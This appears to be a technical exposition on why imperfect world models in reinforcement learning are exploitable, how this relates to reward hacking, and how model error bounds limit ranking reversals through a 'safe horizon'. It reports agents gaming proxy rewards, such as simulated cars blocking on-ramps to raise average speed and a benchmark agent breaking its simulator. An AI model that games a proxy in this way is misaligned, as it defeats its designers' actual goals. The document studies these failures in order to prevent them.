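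The small set in Lemma 3 can lie anywhere, so a non-trivial model that correctly ranks all the policies in one tiny ball must correctly rank every stationary policy. It follows that if a non-trivial model is not equivalent to the truth, every ball, however small, contains a pair of policies that the model ranks in reverse order.

The maze with the missing wall shows how a single error can affect the value of every interior policy. A policy in the interior gives every action some probability in every cell, so an agent following it sometimes walks into the wall. In the model, the agent passes through. This changes the policy's value, if only by a minute amount, which can be enough to reverse the order of two policies whose values are almost the same.

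### Perhaps only bad policies are affected

Corollary 2 shows that, under two natural restrictions, not all reversals involve policies that act at random most of the time. This matters because a learning algorithm is unlikely to end up with such a policy, so reversals limited to those policies would not be a concern.

One restriction keeps only the policies whose value is within ε of the best. Because value changes continuously with the action probabilities, an optimal policy can be altered slightly to give every action a positive probability and still be within ε of the best. All policies in a small enough ball around the altered policy are also within ε of the best. The restricted set therefore contains an open subset, so the theorem applies.

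The other restriction keeps only nearly deterministic policies, meaning that in each state some action has a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. If δ = 0.95, for example, a policy that gives one action 98% probability in each state and spreads the other 2% over the remaining actions can change slightly in any direction while keeping its main action above 95%. Agents that usually take a fixed action in each state and occasionally explore have policies of this kind.

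The corollary is less serious when the policies in the set are near-optimal under the true dynamics. Their true values are then within ε of each other, so picking the wrong one of a reversed pair loses at most ε of true value. But a planner has no access to the true values, so it can only keep the policies that are near-optimal in its model, and their true values may be far apart.

### Perhaps the model is wrong but equivalent

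Corollary 1 does not apply to equivalent models, such as the previous section's blended model, which follows T₁ with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumps to a random state. On the diagonal of the cube, this model and T₁ rank all policies the same way.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) examines blends like this as a way to keep a planner from relying too heavily on scarce data. Combining the data with a uniform prior gives a model of this form, provided the data cover all states equally often.

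The agreement with T₁ breaks down once the policies leave the diagonal. To see why, note that a random jump in the blended model has the same effect as a fresh start, because the task also begins in a random state. Until the first jump, the agent moves according to T₁. A reward t steps ahead counts only if no jump has happened yet, so its weight is 0.9ᵗ × 0.7ᵗ = 0.63ᵗ. Let G be the value of the policy under T₁ with a discount factor of 0.63. After the first jump, the agent can expect the full blended value again, with an average weight of 0.27/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.73 for the delay. Therefore

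J_blend = G + (0.27/0.37) J_blend, which gives J_blend = 3.7G

The blended model ranks all policies in the same order as the true dynamics would with γ = 0.63 instead of 0.9. Its effective horizon is 2.7 steps instead of 10. Rathnam and colleagues proved that the blend and the lower discount factor have the same optimal policy. In this problem the rest of the ranking matches too, because the starting distribution is also uniform.

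A shorter horizon changes which policies look good. Policy X plays a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in the other two states. Policy Y plays a₀ with probability 0.9 in s₀, never in s₁, and with probability 0.1 in s₂. Solving the Bellman equations for both models gives the values in the first two rows of this table. W and Z are two other policies, much closer to the best policy.

| Policy | Probability of a₀ in s₀, s₁, s₂ | Value under T₁ | Value in the blended model |
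|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0, 0 | 2.681 | 2.996 |
| Y | 0.9, 0, 0.1 | 2.691 | 2.961 |
| W | 0.99, 1, 1 | 5.658 | 4.825 |
| Z | 1, 1, 0.95 | 5.663 | 4.818 |
| Best | 1, 1, 1 | 5.699 | 4.847 |

Y is better than X under T₁ but worse in the blended model, so the two models are exploitable on the full set of stationary policies.

In both models a₀ is the better action in every state, but the models differ in where choosing it matters most. Starting from X, a small increase in the probability of a₀ raises the true value at a rate of 3.15 in s₀ and 3.34 in s₂. In the blended model the rates are 1.82 and 1.46. Y moves a tenth of the probability from s₀ to s₂, which at these rates raises the true value but lowers the value in the blended model. The change makes the agent slightly less likely to stay in the rewarding state and more likely to get back to it. An agent that follows X starts in s₂ a third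 of the time but in the long run spends about 61% of its time there, so getting back to the rewarding state matters more to a planner that looks further ahead.

Policies X and Y are worth less than half as much as the best policy. W and Z are within 0.05 of the best true value, and they play a₀ at least 95% of the time in every state. The blended model also reverses the ranking of W and Z, as expected from Corollary 2.

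A test on the eight deterministic policies would not reveal any of this, because T₁ and the blended model rank all eight in the same order, even though the blended model overrates the worst one by about half.

By the same Cramer's rule, value is also a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities. For a model to be trivial or equivalent on all stationary policies, its gradients must align with those of T₁ (or be zero) at every policy, which gives polynomial equations in its transition probabilities. The blended model violates these equations, so they don't hold for every model, and the models that satisfy them have zero volume among all transition models. If a model's errors were spread continuously over all its transition probabilities, it would be exploitable with probability 1. The errors of trained models have more structure than that, so the calculation supports "nearly every"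 as a statement about possible models but doesn't give the probability that a particular model is exploitable.

Even an error about something irrelevant can destroy equivalence. Suppose a machine has a lamp that is red or green and has no effect on anything. One policy works only when the lamp is green, and another works only when it is red. If the lamp is green most of the time but the model predicts red, the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A competent planner would not be harmed, because a policy that ignores the lamp and always works is best in either case. The model is still exploitable under the definition, because it ranks this one pair of policies incorrectly.

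### Perhaps the policy set is finite

The theorem doesn't apply when an engineer has to choose among twenty trained policies, because a finite set of policies has no volume. It also doesn't apply to the set of all deterministic policies when there are finitely many states and actions, since that set is finite too.

Exploitation can occur even on a finite set of policies. In the maze, two policies were enough for a reversal. But some imperfect models are safe on a finite set. In the three-state problem, the true values of the eight deterministic policies are at least 0.17 apart, so any model that gets each value right to within 0.08 must put them in the correct order. More generally, if no two policies in a finite set have the same true value, every model close enough to the truth is equivalent on that set. A set with volume has no such minimum gap, because some of its policies are always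 arbitrarily close in value.

For finite sets, the narrower question is whether a non-trivial, non-equivalent and unexploitable pair of models always exists. Skalse and colleagues had proved that the corresponding pairs of reward functions exist under mild conditions, but the paper's Counterexample 2 shows that similar conditions are not enough for transition models.

The counterexample has two states, s₀ and s₁, each equally likely at the start, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The reward is 1 for playing a₀ in s₀ or a₁ in s₁, and 0 otherwise. The policy set contains three policies. The first always plays the rewarded action, so its value is 1/(1 − γ) under any transition model. The second always plays the unrewarded action, so its value is always 0. The third plays a₀ in both states, so it earns a reward only in s₀. At γ = 0.9, the first two policies have values of 10 and 0, while the third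 has a value between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on the transition model. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so no non-equivalent pair of models exists.

The counterexample refutes a guarantee that a particular kind of safe pair always exists. It isn't a case of exploitation, because no model in it can reverse the ranking of any two policies, so a planner could use any model, however inaccurate, without picking the wrong policy. The paper introduces its discussion with the claim that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets". Examples like the maze show that this is true, but the counterexample doesn't support it.

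Open Question 1 asks for necessary and sufficient conditions under which a task and a finite policy set admit a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unexploitable pair. The paper suggests that there may be no clean answer, because value depends nonlinearly on the transitions. A partial answer is easy to derive. Suppose all the true values in the set are different and some other model reverses two of the policies. Now suppose the true transition probabilities change gradually into those of the other model. Two policies must tie before they can swap places. At the first tie, the intermediate model has lost a distinction but reversed none, so it is unexploitable without being equivalent. This fails only if all the policies tie at the same moment. There is still no simple test of the task and the policy set that would show in advance whether a suitable model exists. This matters less to someone who only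 wants a safe model, because an equivalent model is just as safe and keeps more of the ranking.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. The paper leaves continuous problems, such as controlling a robot arm's joint angles, to future work. It also leaves out partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* notes that under partial observability, the set of policies above a given value can split into separate pieces, so the connectedness that Lemma 3 relies on may not hold.

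Large environments raise another difficulty, even when they are finite. An agent that acts on camera images has far more possible states than its neural network has weights. Adjusting the weights therefore moves the policy only through a thin surface in the space of all policies, which has no volume, like the diagonal in the cube. By Corollary 1, a reversed pair still exists among all stationary policies, but the network may not be able to represent either policy in that pair. Whether a model is exploitable on a set without volume varies from case to case. On the diagonal, T₁ and the blended model are unexploitable, but the paper's computer search found other models that reverse pairs there.

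The theorem also doesn't establish how large a reversal is or how likely a planner is to encounter one. In the three-state problem, the true values of all policies run from 1.23 to 5.70, and mistaking X for the better policy lowers the true value by 0.01. A planner free to choose any policy would play a₀ everywhere in the blended model and lose nothing. Skalse and colleagues made the same reservation about rewards, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Bhamidipaty and colleagues call exploitation essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but add that in practice it is concentrated where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, meaning where it was trained on little data.

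## How model exploitation differs from reward hacking

The definition of model exploitation takes its form from an earlier one about rewards. Designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they give the agent a proxy reward, a substitute that is easier to write down or learn. In reward hacking, the agent earns a lot of proxy reward but does badly by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues made this precise in 2022. They call two reward functions R and R′ hackable, relative to a policy set and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

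J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

Here the transitions stay fixed and the reward changes. In model exploitation, the reward stays fixed and the transitions change.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans, and the true reward for each room is 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, because it never reverses the true ranking of two policies. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it values cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, when the true values are 1 and 2.

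A proxy can also ignore differences between rooms. Suppose it assigns a reward of 1 to each room, while the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so the proxy never reverses the true ranking. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5, but the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom higher, by 2 to 1. A designer therefore has to check every combination of rooms, not just each room separately, to know whether a simplified reward is safe.

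### Visit counts

Let F(s, a) be a policy's visit count for action a in state s, the discounted count from the previous section, in which a visit t steps ahead counts γᵗ. The visit counts of any policy add up to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and the policy's value is

J_R(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

with the sum running over all states and actions.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and a non-trivial reward function defines a direction in which value rises at a constant rate. If two reward functions define different directions, some small moves raise value under one and lower it under the other. A policy set that contains an open subset has room for such a move, so it contains a pair of policies that the two reward functions rank in opposite orders. If the directions are the same, the two reward functions rank all policies identically. This gives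 Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, which states that on a policy set containing an open subset, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recovers this result as Corollary 3 of a theorem that covers both model exploitation and reward hacking.

### Finite policy sets and a correction

Skalse and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for finite policy sets. Their Theorem 2 states that for every reward function R, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to R but not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing R into −R, which reverses the ranking of the policies, and stopping at the first tie, as in the previous section's argument about transitions. The path from R to −R must avoid trivial rewards, which tie all the policies.

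The original theorem assumed only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, which is not enough. One counterexample has one state, two actions, γ = 0.9, and three policies that play the first action with probability 0, 0.5 and 1. Their visit counts are (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), which lie on one line. If the actions pay r₁ and r₂, the policies' values are 10r₂, 5r₁ + 5r₂ and 10r₁. These rise along the line if r₁ is larger, fall if r₂ is larger, and are all equal otherwise. Any reward that ties two of the policies therefore ties all three, so every non-trivial reward has either the same ranking as R or the exact opposite.

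*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves in Proposition 2 that this happens whenever all the visit counts lie on one line, and adds the missing assumption to the theorem. A trivial reward only has to give two different visit counts the same value, which is one condition. The original proof used two conditions, which made its dimension count wrong. With only one condition, the trivial rewards can form a barrier that every path from R to −R must cross. Three policies whose visit counts do not lie on one line impose at least two conditions, so a path can avoid the trivial rewards.

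The correction excludes every set of just two policies, since two points always lie on a line, but it excludes few of the larger sets that anyone would use. Even where the corrected theorem applies, a designer cannot freely choose which distinctions between policies to drop. Skalse and colleagues examined a problem with two states and four deterministic policies. These policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. In each of those 12, only certain pairs of policies can be tied without tying all four.

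### Why the proofs about rewards do not carry over

A policy's value is linear in the reward. Averaging two reward functions gives every policy the average of its two values, because the visit counts stay the same. Changing the transitions changes the visit counts, and value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, which happens with probability q after each step. At γ = 0.9 its value is 1/(0.1 + 0.9q). This is 10 if the machine never breaks and 1 if it breaks after the first step, but at q = 0.5 it is only 1.8, far below the midpoint of 5.5. The argument about fixed directions therefore fails for transition models, and the 2026 proof had to use ratios of polynomials instead.

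Rewards are also less constrained than transitions. A reward can be any number, so reward functions can be added, scaled or negated. Transition probabilities must be nonnegative and sum to one for each state and action, so negating a transition model does not produce another transition model. The proof for finite sets uses −R to reverse the ranking of policies, but there may be no transition model that reverses it. In the previous section's two-state counterexample, the three policies rank in the same order under every transition model.

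### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

Despite these differences, every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. Suppose π is better than π′ under the true transitions T, while the model T′ ranks them the other way round. Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the true transitions and defines a new reward as the difference in visit counts:

R′ = F_T(π′) − F_T(π)

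The reward R′ is positive for whatever π′ does more often than π and negative for whatever it does less often. Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, which is positive. Under the true reward R, π has the higher value, so the pair R and R′ is hackable.

In the maze with the missing wall, suppose the wall is one step from the start and the two routes part at the first move. In the real maze, the policy that heads for the wall moves once and then pushes against the wall at every later step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted visit count of that push is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The corridor policy never pushes there. R′ therefore gives a reward of 9 for each push, 1 for the first move towards the wall, and a negative reward for every step along the corridors. Under R′, the wall policy has a return of 9 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 82, and the corridor policy has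 a negative return.

Nobody would write such a reward, and the error in the maze had nothing to do with the reward. The construction shows that a reward function can also reverse the ranking of the same two policies, but the two failures may still have different causes, and a remedy for one may not work on the other. Repairing the maze model requires adding the missing wall, which a better reward function would not do.

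The construction also handles only one pair of policies at a time, and there may be no reward that reproduces the model's whole ranking. For example, a robot might be able to enter a room and press a button inside. The model wrongly predicts that the robot ends up in the room half the time, whatever it does at the door, so it ranks policies only by how reliably they press the button once inside. In the real environment, a reward for pressing the button also favours policies that enter more often. A reward for staying outside can cancel that advantage for one level of reliability, but not for every level.

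Counterexample 1 shows that the converse of Proposition 3 fails. Let R give a reward of 1 whenever the agent plays action a₁, and let R′ give a reward of 1 whenever it plays a₂. One policy always plays a₁ and the other always plays a₂. At γ = 0.9 their values are 10 and 0 under R, and 0 and 10 under R′, so the rewards are hackable. But no transition model can reverse the ranking of the two policies under R, because neither the policies' actions nor the rewards depend on the state.

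This holds for policies that ignore the state. If the set also includes policies that take a₁ in some states and a₂ in others, their values depend on the transitions, and a reversal may be possible. Model exploitation and reward hacking separate more cleanly in a problem with a single state. Only one transition model exists for such a problem, so model exploitation is impossible on any policy set, but two reward functions can still rank the actions differently.

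### Is the definition too strict?

A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even when both policies are bad and no agent would ever find them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for proxies. They also want to distinguish a reasonable proxy that fails from a reward that never resembled the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

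Their definition starts from a base policy, for example ordinary human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, the true reward measured commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic, but self-driving cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

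Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee. If improvements over the base policy are measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²))

χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts depart from those of the base policy. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. With r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5 if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees improvement. When training penalised this divergence, the true reward in the traffic simulation rose to −1,150, close to the −930 reached by training on the true reward itself. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that this method optimises against one fixed proxy, and proposes optimising for the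 worst case among all correlated proxies.

Under a similar criterion, a world model would fail if its best policy did worse in reality than a base policy. The maze model fails if the base policy follows the corridors. The earlier "swapped" model passes because it ranks the best of three policies first and reverses only the other two, yet it is exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests correlation metrics as one way to refine its own definition, but the bound above would need a new proof because it averages both rewards over the same visit counts, and a wrong transition model produces the wrong visit counts.

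Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It gives the same weight to policies with low proxy reward and high true reward as to policies with high proxy reward and low true reward, although an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind. But simple policies of the first kind can matter if they appear early in training, because designers may come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

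They cover every pair because nobody can reliably predict which policies an optimiser will reach. They cite an agent in the half-cheetah benchmark that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

Much of the strictness comes from the policy set, which can be made smaller. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a proxy reward using human comparisons between rollouts of the trained policy and rollouts of a reference policy. They assume that the comparisons are noise-free and reflect how far each rollout falls short of optimal behaviour, and that the repaired reward agrees with all of them. Under these and some technical assumptions, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. If the policy set contains only these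 two policies, the repaired reward is then unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition and also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion, but the result does not extend to other policies.

### When both the model and the reward are learned

An agent may have to learn both its reward and its transition model, and errors in one can affect the other. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes video world models trained on scores from learned reward models. Some of their videos scored highly but violated the task. The flawed reward had damaged the world model, and a planner might later exploit the resulting errors.

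A learned transition model can also help reduce reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares candidate policies by running them in a transition model and scoring the rollouts with a fixed evaluator. The model can be inexact as long as rollouts that hack the reward still score below those that don't. In a simple box-moving task, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random behaviour worked for this comparison as well as the real environment did.

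When a plan fails, it may be hard to say which component was wrong. Suppose a delivery robot considers a shortcut that takes two steps, without discounting. The learned reward pays 2 for the first step and 8 for the delivery, but the true rewards are 1 and 6. The learned transitions predict that the robot always gets through, while in reality it does so half the time and otherwise earns nothing more. The shortcut's value depends on which components are correct:

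| | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned transitions | 10 | 7 |
| True transitions | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the ordinary route is worth 5 under all four combinations of true or learned reward and true or learned transitions. The robot chooses the shortcut, and it would stop only if both the reward and the transitions were corrected. The failure fits both definitions. With the true reward, the shortcut is worth 7 under the learned transitions and 4 under the true ones, so the ranking of the routes reverses, which is exploitation. With the true transitions, the ranking also reverses between the learned reward and the true one, which is hacking. But a test that compared the transition models using only the learned reward would show no reversal, because the shortcut ranks first under both.

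Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give an exact formula for dividing the gap between a policy's true value J and its predicted value Ĵ over a fixed number of steps:

J − Ĵ = Σₜ E[(r − r̂) + (P − P̂)V̂ₜ₊₁]

The average is over the states and actions the policy visits in the real environment. The first term is the error in the reward. The second is the error in the next-state probabilities P, weighted by V̂, the value the learned model assigns to each next state. For the shortcut, the reward errors are −1 on the first step and −2 on the delivery, which happens half the time, for a total of −2. The transition error is 0.5 × 8 − 8 = −4. The two terms add up to −6, which accounts for the fall from 10 to 4.

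This division is exact, but it depends on which error is corrected first. Correcting the reward first lowers the value from 10 to 7, and correcting the transitions then lowers it to 4, so each error appears to add 3. The order matters because a wrong prediction about the delivery has a larger effect when the learned reward for it is too high.

A log of a failed rollout records each next state, so it can reveal wrong transitions directly. It reveals wrong rewards only if someone can supply the true reward for each step. If people judge the rollouts, what they are asked matters. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that someone asked about task success may prefer a rollout that passes through a wall, even though they would reject it if asked whether it was realistic. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that an error can pass through several parts of a system before it does harm, so the fault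 may also lie in the observations or in the agent's memory.

Even a complete log covers only the policy that the agent chose, so it cannot show whether the model undervalues another one. Zhu and colleagues prove a related limit on telling a bad planner from a bad model. They attribute to the planner the part of the lost value that would remain if it had a perfect model. For a total loss of c, they construct environments that produce identical logs even though the planner's part ranges from 0 to c. Any estimate based on the logs must therefore be wrong by at least c/2 on average in some of these environments. Their world model includes the reward, so the theorem does not address whether an error lies in the reward or the transitions. That question faces a similar obstacle, though, because the missing information is about actions that the agent never took, and obtaining it requires trying them.

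## How large a reversal can be, given model error and planning horizon

If a model estimates every policy's value to within some margin, it can reverse the ranking of two policies only when their true values are close, so a bound on value error also bounds the size of a reversal. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy's value exceeds the effective horizon h = 1/(1−γ).

### The simulation lemma

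A simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its true value. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first one for an algorithm that builds a model while exploring an unknown environment. Suppose each transition probability and average reward in the model is within α of the true number. With N states, T steps and a largest possible return of G, every policy's return in the model is within ε of its true return if α is of the order of (ε/(NTG))². The proof sets aside all paths that cross a very unlikely transition, because together they add little to the return. On any other path, each transition probability is within a small percentage of the true one, and so is the product of T of them.

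Later versions compare whole next-state distributions. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The total variation distance is half of that, because the L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model has too little and once where it has too much. For the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the L1 distance is 0.4 and the total variation distance is 0.2. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance over all states and actions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the L1 distance, so its error term equals 2δ.

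In terms of δ, the usual simulation lemma is

|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

To derive the formula, let e be the largest error in the model's value for any state. In one step, the model assigns a share δ of the probability to the wrong next states. A wrong next state can change the remaining value by at most 1/(1−γ), so this adds an error of at most γδ/(1−γ). The model's values at the next states are also off by up to e, which adds at most γe. Therefore e ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γe, which gives e ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

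At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a bound of 990, which is useless because values in this case cannot exceed 100. The bound is this large because the recursion adds another 10% of misplaced probability at every step, for a total of 500% after 50 steps.

### Counting what the two models still share

Lobel and Parr avoid this overcounting by tracking the overlap between the two models. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For the pair above it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

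When the same policy runs under both models, the agent's state has the same distribution in each at time 0, so the overlap is 1. If the overlap at time t is m, then it is at least m(1 − δ) one step later, because the two next-state distributions from each shared state overlap by at least 1 − δ. The overlap at time t is therefore at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, and the share of misplaced probability, which is 1 minus the overlap, is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.1, this bound is about 65% after 10 steps and 99.5% after 50, and it never exceeds 100%.

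The shared part earns the same rewards under both models. At worst, the rest earns 1 per step under one model and 0 under the other, so the values differ by at most

B = Σₜ γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

Written with the effective horizon, this is

B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The numerator is the old bound. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 10.9, so the limit falls from 990 to 90.8. The two bounds nearly agree when (h − 1)δ is much smaller than 1. Lobel and Parr show that the old bound is the best linear approximation to the new one for small errors.

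The second term of B corresponds to a policy that earns 1 at every step in the real environment but can be valued in the model as if the discount factor were γ(1 − δ) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

The same argument applies to planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting. For 50 steps and δ = 0.1, the old method gives a limit of 122.5, although no policy can earn more than 50. The overlap method gives a limit of 40.1.

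### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this bound to separate negligible reversals from serious ones. Two transition models T and T′ are ε-exploitable on a policy set if it contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε

Each model must prefer its own choice by more than ε. At ε = 0 this is the original definition of exploitability.

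Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms by policy gives

[J_T(π) − J_T′(π)] + [J_T′(π′) − J_T(π′)] > 2ε

Each bracket compares one policy's value under the two models, so neither can exceed B. An ε-exploitable pair therefore requires B > ε, and the models are ε-unexploitable whenever B ≤ ε. Since B grows with h, there is a longest effective horizon at which B ≤ ε still holds. Setting B = ε gives a quadratic equation,

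h² − (1 + ε)h + ε − ε/δ = 0

and its positive solution is the safe horizon of Theorem 2:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 this reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. Corollary 4 shows that the models are ε-unexploitable whenever h < √(ε/δ), a rougher rule that is easier to remember.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Matching discount factor | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
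| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 | 100 |

A model must be about a hundred times more accurate to plan about ten times further ahead with the same tolerance. The Minecraft agent Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor of 0.997, at which a tolerance of 1 would require the model error δ to be about 0.000009.

Rearranged, the square-root rule limits reversals to h²δ, which is 100δ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. This limit is informative only when δ is below 1 − γ, because above that, the limit exceeds any value in the problem.

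Longer horizons require a much more accurate model partly because ε stays fixed while values grow. A tolerance of 1 is a tenth of the highest possible value at h = 10, but a hundredth at h = 100. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to 10% of h, setting B = h/10 gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ). That is about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001, so the safe horizon grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ.

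### Two actions that swap places

No tighter bound than B is possible in terms of δ and γ alone, because in one small problem the reversal is exactly B. The agent starts in a working state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The only other state is a broken one, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. Under T, action a₀ always keeps the agent in the working state, while a₁ moves it to the broken state with probability δ. Under T′, the two actions swap roles. The total variation distance between T and T′ in the working state is therefore δ for both actions.

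The safe action is worth h and the risky one h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). Each model assigns these two values to opposite policies:

| | Always a₀ under T | Always a₁ under T | Always a₀ under T′ | Always a₁ under T′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10 |
| γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 | 100 | 50.25 | 50.25 | 100 |

In the second row, the model places 99% of the next-state probability correctly after every action, yet a planner that trusts it still chooses the policy worth half as much as the best one. This happens because the error can take effect at any of about a hundred steps, and no later step makes up for the loss once the machine breaks.

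In most problems the damage is smaller. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the limits with the largest actual reversals in its three-state problem, for policies that choose a₀ with the same probability in every state and γ = 0.9:

| Alternative to T₁ | δ | Largest actual reversal | Limit B | Square-root limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
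| Partly reversed | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| Fully reversed | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

Of the two exploitable models, the partly reversed one has the larger error, but its largest reversal is less than a sixth the size of the fully reversed model's. The fully reversed model's largest reversal is nearly as large as it could be for these policies, whose true values span only 4.47. Whether an error changes the ranking depends on which states gain probability and which lose it, which δ does not measure.

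### Small reversals and large losses

A model can be ε-unexploitable for a small ε and still lead a planner to choose a much worse policy. Suppose two policies have true values of 10 and 0, and a model estimates them at 5.0 and 5.1. The pair is not 0.5-exploitable because the model's estimates differ by only 0.1, but a planner that picks the policy with the higher estimate still loses 10 in true value.

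A reversal very close to this can happen with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose a machine has two settings. Setting A gives a reward of 1 per step and never breaks the machine, but the model predicts a 10% chance of breaking it at each step. Setting B gives a reward of 0.11 per step and has a 10% chance of breaking the machine at each step, but the model predicts a 10% chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever instead. Always choosing A has a true value of 10, but the model values it at 5.26. Always choosing B has a true value of 0.58, but the model values it at 5.32. The planner therefore chooses B and loses 9.42. No two policies differ by more than 0.06 in the model, so the models are 0.06-unexploitable.

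The definition requires a large gap under both models because it is meant to capture confident disagreement. A planner, however, picks the top-ranked policy even when the gap is small.

The condition B ≤ ε in the safe-horizon theorem does limit the loss, because it controls the error in each value and not just the size of reversals. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best one in the model. Lobel and Parr split the regret into three parts:

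J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

where J is the true value and Ĵ the value in the model. The first and last parts are each at most B. The middle part is zero or negative, since π̂ is the model's favourite. Within the safe horizon, then, the planner loses at most 2B, which is at most 2ε. In the machine example 2B is 9.47, so the loss of 9.42 nearly reaches the limit.

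In a finite policy set, the learned model must preserve the order of any two policies whose true values differ by more than 2B. For the eight deterministic policies of the three-state problem, a δ below about 0.00095 guarantees a correct ranking. The equivalent alternative ranks them correctly even when δ is roughly 150 times larger.

### A worst case over every state

The main practical objection to these bounds is that δ is the largest error anywhere, including in states that no sensible policy visits. In the maze with the missing wall, only one transition in the model is wrong, but the agent always moves on in the model and always stays in place in reality, so δ = 1. The safe horizon is then only 1 + ε, and at γ = 0.9 the limit on value errors is 9, while the actual errors are 0.729 for the wall route and 0 for the corridors.

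If both the environment and the model are deterministic, δ can only be 0 or 1, because total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. A model that places a robot's hand a millimetre off has the same δ of 1 as a model that places it a metre off. Lobel and Parr point to related bounds that avoid this problem for dynamics that change smoothly with the state.

An exact version of the lemma shows which errors matter. In lecture slides for a course on reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes it as

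Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P − P̂)V^π

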